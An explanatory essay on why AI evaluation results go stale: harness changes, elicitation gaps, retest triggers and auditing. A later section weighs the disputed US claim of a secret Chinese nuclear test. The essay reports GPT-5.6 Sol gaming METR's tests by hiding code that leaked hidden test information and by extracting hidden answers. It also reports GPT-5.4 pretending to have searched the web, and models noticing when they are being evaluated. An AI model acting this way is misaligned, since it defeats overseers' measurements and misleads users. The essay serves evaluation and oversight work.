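An old test result may no longer support the conclusion readers drew from it, even if customers are using exactly the model that evaluators tested. Since the test, someone may have found a way to get better performance from the same weights, or discovered a fault in the test itself.

### The same weights with a better memory

In 2023 Davidson and three colleagues published "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining". Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite it in *Declare and Justify* to warn that evaluators can wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task if they leave out such improvements.

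In September 2026, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on its ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, with only the harness and the settings changed (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew long.

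The two headline scores came from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it acts. ARC Prize also published the scores at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have raised the reasoning effort from none to maximum, seen the score rise from 35% to 63%, and concluded that 63% was the model's limit. Changing how the model remembered its earlier moves improved the score more than all the extra reasoning did, and it cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from $26,000 to about $17,000.

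OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

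OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm the effect. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness because it puts every company's model behind the same minimal interface. OpenAI replies that its products use the other settings. Ranking models requires a common harness, but finding out what a product's users could achieve requires the best harness those users can get. Sol's low score had never been a good measure of what users could achieve, so it had not expired.

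Confusing the two harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better than Sol, but about 37 of the apparent 92 points of progress came from the change of harness and settings.

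### Why failures expire sooner than successes

Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities usually can't test the dangerous act itself. Barnett and Thiergart describe how evaluators instead list the ways a model could cause harm, devise safer proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. This inference holds only if any model that could do the dangerous act could also do the proxy task, and if the evaluators tried hard enough. Later research can show that either assumption was wrong, even if the model hasn't changed.

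Even the number of attempts can affect a test result. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of failing 20 times in a row, and the evaluators may well report that it cannot do the task. A user who lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Evaluators can allow for this by taking the best of many attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked this basic technique or had not prompted the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

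A result showing that a model cannot do a task should have an expiry date, because better methods may later get the model to do it. Better methods cannot overturn a genuine success. If a model broke into a practice network in March, that version with those tools can do it for as long as anyone can run it, so the record needs to give the exact version and setup. A customer who wants a model for routine work needs more than one success, because a single success doesn't show how often the model will succeed again.

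A test in which a model refused every dangerous request belongs with the failures, because one new way of phrasing a request can be enough to disprove the claim that the model always refuses.

### When the test itself wears out

All of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness were above 96%, which left less room for improvement than the Standard harness did. With the Provider Adapter harness, the test could hardly distinguish Astra from a stronger successor.

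A test can also fail because the model cheats. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated on the same kind of harness.

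The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the evaluators drop those three tasks. Whether it passes the 50% mark therefore depends on the scoring rule. Dropping tasks also removes data on the longest ones if the model cheats mostly on those. METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

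METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule gives the lowest figure, which makes it a poor choice for anyone worried that the model is too capable, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It based this on other test scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That seems reasonable, but a fault in those scores or a break in the trend would be a reason to reopen the conclusion.

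Evaluators can repair a worn-out test by closing the loopholes and adding longer tasks. They should also run an older model on the repaired version, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the scores comes from the models or from the repairs.

### How often developers test again

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks published in September 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic once finished an evaluation three days late. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the extra days had allowed better elicitation and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. That is a fair point, because a rushed finding that a model can't do something is weak evidence. But a longer interval also gives others more time to find a better elicitation method before the next test.

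The old policy had also mentioned a sixfold buffer for scaling models up. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it had no technique for predicting one with confidence. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, relied on a looser judgement. The company could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for stronger ones.

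Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the deadline applies to reports. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, with evaluation results for each. The rules for these reports set no maximum age for the results. Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

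- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both triggers apply to a stronger or riskier model. Neither covers a better harness for an old model or the discovery that a test was faulty, so those would normally wait for the next Risk Report. A report only has to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. If reports came out six months apart, a harness that appeared just after one cut-off date might not be reported for about seven months.

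Whether a fixed interval between tests is short enough also depends on how quickly new abilities appear. Barnett and Thiergart found a common pattern in the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. The developers would look for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and stop or add precautions if they found them. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough, and the tests frequent enough, to catch the precursors in time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict how long the gap will be, or be sure that there will be one.

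METR has used conditions instead of a date to decide when a result expires. After evaluating GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. When OpenAI later released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended that judgement to it, on the grounds that nothing risk-critical had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could use. METR also estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. An assessor can reuse this approach for other models, because the reasons an old finding still applies also show which changes would make it expire.

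A judgement can expire before any test result changes. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research, which is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its former rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a prospectus filing on 10 November. The company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had said in its safety report for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

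### Arguments that list their assumptions

By February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out dangerous abilities by testing alone. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. So it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work.

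Reports of this kind resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides its conclusion into claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. When an assumption fails, an assessor can see which claims depended on it and reassess only those.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, a developer would have to justify three assumptions: that it has considered every relevant route to harm, that its proxy tasks are good stand-ins, and that its elicitation was adequate. For forecasts about future models, it would have to justify seven more. Outside experts would review the justifications.

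They think a developer might be able to justify the assumption about elicitation when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators can use a version without safety training and train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still fail, members of the public with fewer resources will probably fail too. This comparison doesn't help when the danger is a model acting on its own, because evaluators would then need to find the limit of what the model can do by any method, and nobody knows how to show that they have reached it.

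Barnett and Thiergart also propose halting development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They say many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, so in practice this would stop much of the most advanced work. Even people who reject that proposal can use the list of assumptions to decide when to test again. Each assumption can become a retest trigger, which is a stated event or date after which an old result no longer counts until somebody repeats the test.

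Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. Four further claims support it:

1. experience with earlier models
2. experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial
3. the particular training that the current models received
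4. an assessment of the models' behaviour

If Anthropic changed its training methods, it would have to reconsider the third claim but could keep most of the first. The report also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. If they are, that would weaken the fourth claim the most.

The more assumptions a conclusion depends on, the sooner it is likely to need revision. Suppose it depends on four, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in any year. The probability that all four still hold is 81% after one year and 66% after two. If nobody has reopened a safety case for several years, the reason may simply be that nobody is checking its assumptions.

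Anthropic's policy partly guards against relying on outdated test results by requiring each Risk Report to describe important changes to the company's safeguards since the previous report and what they mean for overall risk. The company must also explain any decision it made between reports to use a risky new model internally.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Evaluators often choose questions because they are hard or likely to provoke failures, and models may recognise such questions as a test and behave differently. Good or bad results on them may therefore reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's staff tried another approach in 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in these steps:

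1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. AI graders look for known kinds of misbehaviour and for new ones. The rate of each known kind becomes the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the staff compare the two rates.

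The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When a type of misbehaviour had become more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was correct in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%). Using a standard set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past gave the right direction in 7 of the 13 (54%). The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

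For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Many of the rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. So old results can, on average, be a good guide to a modest update. But an assessor doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, and the simulation helps with the ones that do.

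Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since changed the part of the system they suspect, but they still need to show on a new release that this solves the problem.

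The real rates also changed while a model was in service, and for the typical kind of misbehaviour they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions during those periods, so the weights may not be the cause, but a customer would notice the behaviour either way. A rate from the week of release may be a poor guide to the same service three months later, and Williams and colleagues suspect that forecasts would improve if they used only the most recent conversations.

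Older conversations still have some value. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method picked the better behaved of two models 64% of the time.

Simulated conversations are much less useful for predicting rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a tool that didn't exist at the time. The main study excluded business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so its accuracy figures apply to ordinary chat. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal programming work, another model imitated the responses of the software tools. When that model had access to the original code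 and records, an AI judge could hardly tell the imitations from real responses.

### Retest triggers for one model

Suppose a software company uses one fixed version of a model to repair faults in its code and answer customers' questions. All the figures here are invented. The company has three test results from January:

- **Hacking:** the model succeeds half the time on exercises that take a skilled person two hours. The company would need stronger safeguards if this rose to eight hours.
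- **Repairs:** the model correctly repaired 270 of 300 faults.
- **Safe answers:** in 30,000 simulated conversations it gave no harmful answers, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.01%.

The hacking result is a "cannot do it" claim, so it needs an expiry date. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, so the margin is two doublings. The evaluators say they may have missed a method that would double the figure, so the uncertainty is one doubling. If they expect better methods to add one doubling every eight months, the margin will equal the uncertainty after eight months. A new test takes a month and stronger safeguards take two, so the company should start testing again no later than five months after January's result.

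A single new harness could use up the whole margin in a day, so the company also needs triggers that don't depend on the calendar.

| Event | Result to reopen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Five months have passed | hacking | repeat the exercises with the best current methods |
| Somebody publishes a method that greatly raises this model's scores on a related test | hacking | run a short check within two weeks |
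| The company wants to give the model a new tool or wider access | all three | test before switching it on |
| The repair tasks leak, or the model exploits a loophole in them | repairs | replace the affected tasks and test again |
| The code now includes a programming language that the test left out | repairs | test that language separately |
| Reviewers find ten harmful answers in a month | safe answers | look for the cause and simulate recent conversations |
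| The provider replaces the model, or regular checks suggest that it has changed without notice | all three | treat the old results as provisional |

The threshold of ten comes from the January bound. If reviewers check 50,000 conversations a month and the true rate is 0.01%, they should find five harmful answers on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. One very serious answer should trigger an investigation whatever the count.

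Too many full retests would lead to the rushed work that Anthropic wanted to avoid, so the second event in the table calls for a short check first. The company could try the new method once on each of ten eight-hour exercises. If the model's true success rate has reached 50%, it will complete three or more about 95% of the time, compared with about 7% of the time if the rate is only 10%. Three successes are therefore a sensible threshold for a full retest, provided reviewers confirm the model did not cheat.

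The company should also decide in January what it will do while it waits for a new result. For the hacking claim, it could cut off the model's access to outside networks as soon as the short check reaches three successes, and restore access only if the full retest shows that the limit is still well below eight hours.

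## Checking capability claims that outsiders have not verified

A company that uses an AI model can test it on its own tasks. Outsiders usually can't check an AI laboratory's claim that its model can break into networks, and they certainly can't check one government's accusation that another has secretly tested a nuclear weapon. They have the claimant's word, perhaps some partial data, and comments from experts who have seen little more than they have. They can still work out how much confidence the claim deserves and what evidence would change that assessment.

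### A procedure in five steps

1. State the claim so that it could fail. "Our model hacks like an expert" can't fail, because nobody has said what an expert does. "This version, with these tools, takes over this practice network in at least three of ten attempts" can.
2. List what people should be able to observe if the claim is true, and how likely they would be to observe the same things if it were false.
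3. Grade the access behind each piece of evidence.
4. Set dates for review, along with events that would bring the review forward.
5. Record what has changed at each review: the wording of the claim, the evidence or the system itself.

Four grades are enough for the third step.

| Grade | What the outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | repeat the check without the claimant's help | run a published proof through a proof checker |
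| B | run a new test, using access that the claimant controls | test an unreleased model |
| C | inspect the claimant's records | read the logs of a company's own test |
| D | read the claimant's summary | read a press release |

The grade shows who can check the evidence, not how much it proves. A faint signal in public data gets grade A even though it may prove very little. A secret recording could be conclusive for the few people allowed to hear it and still get grade D.

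The fifth step prevents the common mistake of taking firmer language for new evidence. Officials or companies may repeat a claim more and more firmly for months without adding evidence.

### When silence counts as evidence

Finding no trace of something is evidence against it only if it would probably have left one. Suppose that investigators would have found a trace by now with probability d if a claim were true, and that a false claim leaves none. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − d. The table starts from even odds.

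| Chance that a true claim would have left a trace (d) | Probability of the claim after finding none |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

The value of d depends on how hard people have looked. If a long proof contains a mistake and each reader has an independent 10% chance of noticing it, one reader's silence is weak evidence that the proof is correct, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 readers would notice the mistake. The value of d also depends on whether the search could have found the trace at all, so a thousand people who read only the summary of the proof add almost nothing to it.

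### Claude Mythos Preview and simulated attacks

Anthropic made strong claims in 2026 about the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then ran its own trials. In April the model completed a simulated cyber-attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

These runs raised the evidence from grade D to grade B. A model is very unlikely to complete a long attack by luck, so even three completions are good evidence that the April version could do it under AISI's conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes out of 10 runs from 7% to 65%.

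The May trial tested a newer version than the April trial, so its result can't confirm the April success rate. It also doesn't prove that the newer version was better. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. AISI ran both trials, so a fault in its simulation or scoring could have affected both results.

A different team would have to run the April version with the same task, tools and computing budget for a clean repeat. AISI could also compare the two versions by running them side by side, but it would need about 42 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 30% to 60%.

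A simulated attack also covers only one kind of hacking claim. If a developer says that its model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers can check each flaw without access to the model. The developer shouldn't publish a flaw before the maintainers repair it, but it can publish a hash of the flaw's description immediately and the description after the repair. Anyone can then confirm that the description existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't show whether the model or an employee found the flaw.

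### Checked and unchecked proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof is grade A evidence because anyone with a suitable computer can check it by running the kernel, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. Lean gives every expression a value, so it defines 1/0 as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are restricted to 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement that overlooks these conventions can be true in Lean but mean something different from the English version. Its assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case anything follows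 from them. The reader should also use Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, because an author can add an axiom or leave a marked gap.

Without a formal proof, a human expert has to follow the whole argument to check a result. Outsiders could estimate the quality of the unchecked manuscripts by thoroughly refereeing 30 chosen at random. If all 30 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the share with serious errors would be about 10%. That would help judge the collection, but anyone who wanted to build on a particular theorem would still have to check it. In the first weeks, the absence of reported errors is very weak evidence of correctness, because few people have had time to read most of the manuscripts.

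Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the model worked without human help, or how often it succeeds. Outsiders could check whether it had help by giving it new problems and examining the full record of its work. As with the Trident flights, they can't work out the success rate from the count of 722 without knowing the number of attempts.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic chose the meaning of "leads" and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. For outsiders, the figure is grade D evidence.

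The result depends on the unit of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, but its tasks would each take a person one hour and the others would each take ten hours. It then leads 26% of the tasks but 3.4% of the hours of work. Anthropic's figure might hold up under either measure, but the two would imply very different things about how fast research could go without people.

Rating errors also matter. The low February figure offers some reassurance, because a rating model that often misclassified human-led work as Claude's would have produced a figure above 1% that month, provided that Anthropic used the same rater and rules. But the work may have been easier to classify in February, when Claude may have had only a small part in most tasks. By August it may have written most of the code in many projects that people still directed. If the rater recognised 90% of the work that Claude led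 in August but wrongly credited it with 15% of the rest, a reported 26% would correspond to a true share of about 15%.

To check the figure, outside researchers could first write down what "leads" requires, for example that Claude chose the next experiment and no person changed the choice. They could then draw a random sample of tasks from Anthropic's records and have at least two people rate each one without knowing the month or the model's rating. With 400 tasks and a true share of 26%, the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points either way. If the raters often disagreed with each other, the definition would need more work before anyone relied on the percentage.

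Anthropic could test what the percentage is supposed to indicate by randomly assigning comparable projects either to continue with Claude in the lead or to have a person choose each step. It could then compare how long the projects took and whether independent reviewers thought the results were sound. If the projects led by people finished just as fast, Claude's leadership would matter less than the figure suggests.

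### Hidden questions

In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions and answers from the developer, so that a model cannot have learned them in training. Comparing scores on hidden and public questions can also show whether earlier scores were too high. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 public questions correctly and 150 of 200 hidden ones. Chance would almost never produce a gap of 15 percentage points, but the hidden questions may be harder. The tester can check this with an older model, trained before the public questions were published. If that model's scores on the two sets differ by only 2 points, difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

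Test questions are hard to keep secret. When a tester sends them to a developer's service, they pass through the developer's computers, and the tester has to trust the developer's promise not to store them or train on them. Running the model on a neutral computer avoids this, but many developers would not hand over their weights. Secrecy also prevents other experts from finding faulty questions. A tester can publish some questions after each round and replace them, but this gradually uses up the supply.

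### Access for auditors

With the least access, outside auditors use the same service as customers. With more access, they can read the model's hidden reasoning, switch off its filters, train it further to bring out abilities, and compare internal records with what the company published. Checking a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous requires the most access, because a customer's attempts may fail due to a filter rather than a lack of ability.

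The developer usually decides which auditors get access, for how long and what they may publish. Auditors who need its goodwill to get the next audit have a reason to be lenient, especially if it also pays them. They may also depend on evidence they did not produce, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol using scores that OpenAI had shared. An agreement signed before the work starts can give auditors the right to publish any conclusion they reach and to list the records or tests they asked for and did not get. Readers without access still have to trust the auditors, but they don't have to rely on the developer alone.

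### Cryptographic proof of which model was tested

Cryptography could help show that users are getting the same system that was tested in a published evaluation. The developer would first publish a hash of the weights, instructions and settings, which commits it to one exact version without revealing it. For each answer in the test, it would then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed version gave that answer to that question, revealing nothing else about the weights. Outsiders could check these proofs, and customers could later ask for the same kind of proof to confirm that they were using the tested version.

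Producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave an answer takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The method also has to fix how numbers are rounded, which can differ between chips, and how the model makes its partly random word choices. An option that takes less computing is a secure chip that calculates the hash of whatever model it loads and signs the result. Outsiders must then trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Neither method detects changes to a filter that was not included in the hash.

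A proof of identity doesn't prevent selective reporting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 20 tasks. If the developer runs the whole test ten times independently, there is a 45% chance that at least one run will reach 70% or better, and the developer could publish only that run with a valid proof. The developer should therefore also commit in advance to the number of runs and report them all.

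### The accusation against China and Russia

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear testing. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, quote him as saying that China had "conducted nuclear explosive tests, including preparing for tests" with yields in the hundreds of tons. His wording runs together tests that took place and tests that China planned, so an assessor should separate his claims:

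- China set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020.
- It has prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.
- It hid its testing because it knew that the tests broke its commitments.

Only the first claim includes a date on which outsiders can look for evidence. That claim also depends on what counts as a nuclear explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the countries that negotiated the test ban treaty all understood it to prohibit any self-sustaining chain reaction. But the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think it allows very small ones. The stricter definition is the right one for checking the accusation because the United States uses it. But it makes the claim hard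 to refute, because an explosion could meet the definition and still be too small for outsiders to detect.

China called the accusation of nuclear testing "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The denial is almost no evidence either way, because a government would deny the charge whether it was guilty or innocent. The United States also has an interest in making the accusation. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, cited suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations for testing. That interest is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

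The accusation against Russia is older and harder to check. Rodgers and Bermudez report in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2019 that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests. DiNanno said that the annual US report on compliance with arms treaties had since found that Russia carried out tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. He gave no date for a Russian test in the remarks that Hansler and Atwood quote, and in March he told senators that he could not say much about the yields in an open hearing. The Straits Times reported that Russia denies the charge. Outsiders cannot tell which recordings to examine without knowing when a test took place, so the public evidence remains at grade D.

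### What the instruments recorded in June 2020

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the test ban treaty, already runs a worldwide monitoring system. Its 307 certified stations and laboratories, out of a planned 337, measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air and collect traces of radioactivity. On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO's head said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) that the system had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test. He added that it can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

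The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that one of its ambassadors had cited this statement to refute the accusation. The statement is strong evidence against an explosion that the system would have registered as 500 tonnes or more, which would probably have left a clear signal. A much smaller explosion would be unlikely to leave one, so the lack of a clear signal is only weak evidence against it. Lewis also found no sign of a test in public seismic data, and Rodgers and Bermudez found none in several geological databases.

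On 17 February, Yeaw gave an exact time, 09:18 UTC, and a magnitude of 2.75. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal came from a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km from Lop Nur, China's test site. Other analysts also found something once they knew when to look. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level. He said that this data alone could not show their cause with confidence. His two statements are compatible, because the first concerned events that the system could recognise as consistent with a nuclear test. But they show that finding nothing can be weak evidence that nothing happened when the signal is weak and nobody knows exactly when to look.

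### What experts made of the signal

Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But he told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and came from only one station, so a natural event was still possible. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

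*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German policy institute SWP, is more suspicious of China, though it also calls the evidence inconclusive. It describes the two events as explosions, which Floyd did not, but suggests that the second could have been an underground collapse after the first. Floyd's approximate locations are nearly 60 km apart, which is too far for an explosion and a collapse in one place unless the locations are badly wrong. They may be, since NORSAR said it could not precisely locate the signal it found.

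SWP also assumes that China muffled the explosion, uses that assumption to calculate a much larger yield, and then treats the yield as a sign that the explosion was nuclear. This reasoning is circular. Without muffling, the calculated yield would be much smaller and would no longer support the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear.

The signal's value as evidence depends heavily on how US officials chose the time. Suppose the region has five small events a year that look like explosions. Analysts who search a year of recordings will find about five, and any one of them is poor evidence of a test. If a spy or an intercepted message had pointed to a single minute, the chance of such an event in that minute by coincidence would be about one in 100,000, and finding one would be strong evidence that the source was right about an explosion. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United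 States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear programme, takes the claim seriously partly because secret intelligence may support it. He also points to years of construction at Lop Nur. But China may be preparing experiments that the treaty allows, and SWP notes similar building at the American and Russian sites, which makes the construction weaker evidence for the claim.

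Satellite images do not show whether China carried out the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from 25 June, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have tested in another part of the site, or that a test in those tunnels might have left nothing visible from above.

The public evidence therefore supports the claim that something small shook the ground in the region at 9:18. There is some evidence that it was an explosion, but very little that it was nuclear. Even proof of a nuclear explosion would not establish its purpose. Ankit Panda, another Carnegie expert, told NPR that China might have been checking that its weapons would not explode by accident. Rodgers and Bermudez recall an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons.

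### What has changed since the first US concerns

| Date | Official US position | New public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | "concerns" about Chinese activity, with "tests or experiments" probable in 2018 | none about a particular explosion |
| 6 February 2026 | China tested on 22 June 2020 | the date |
| 17 February 2026 | the event was very probably an explosion, and consistent with a nuclear test | the time, the magnitude and weak seismic signals |
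| 24 March 2026 | the Chinese programme has yields in the hundreds of tons | none |
| 30 September 2026 | the United States has "determined" that China tested | none about the 2020 event |

The War Zone noted that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such Chinese tests, although it repeated the accusation against Russia. Officials may have reached a new conclusion between then and February 2026, or only decided to make an old one public. A former official told Hansler and Atwood that the government had declassified the information about the 2020 test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American detection experiments from 2021 to 2023 may have helped analysts interpret old recordings.

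### Improving the chance of a trace

In the NNSA's detection experiment of September 2026, staff released tracer substances along with a chemical explosion. They took measurements with instruments including seismometers, electromagnetic and low-frequency sound sensors, and samplers for the tracers. Because they know the time, place and size of the explosion, they can compare the signals with what their models predicted. The NNSA says the results will help it check those models and refine its detection algorithms.

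If the work succeeds, a small test will be more likely to leave a recognisable trace, so the absence of one will be stronger evidence in future that no test took place. The work does not test the accusation against China, although the NNSA repeats that accusation as a finding in its announcement. The rock in Nevada may carry vibrations differently from the rock at Lop Nur, and a chemical explosion does not produce everything that a nuclear one does. Recordings from 2020 also contain only what the instruments picked up at the time.

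Outsiders could learn more from data gathered closer to the test site. The Star Tribune mentioned a proposal for seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada test site. Analysts could also compare the 2020 signal with recordings of China's known tests. Liang cites two Livermore experts who wrote that such comparisons may let the monitoring system detect new explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

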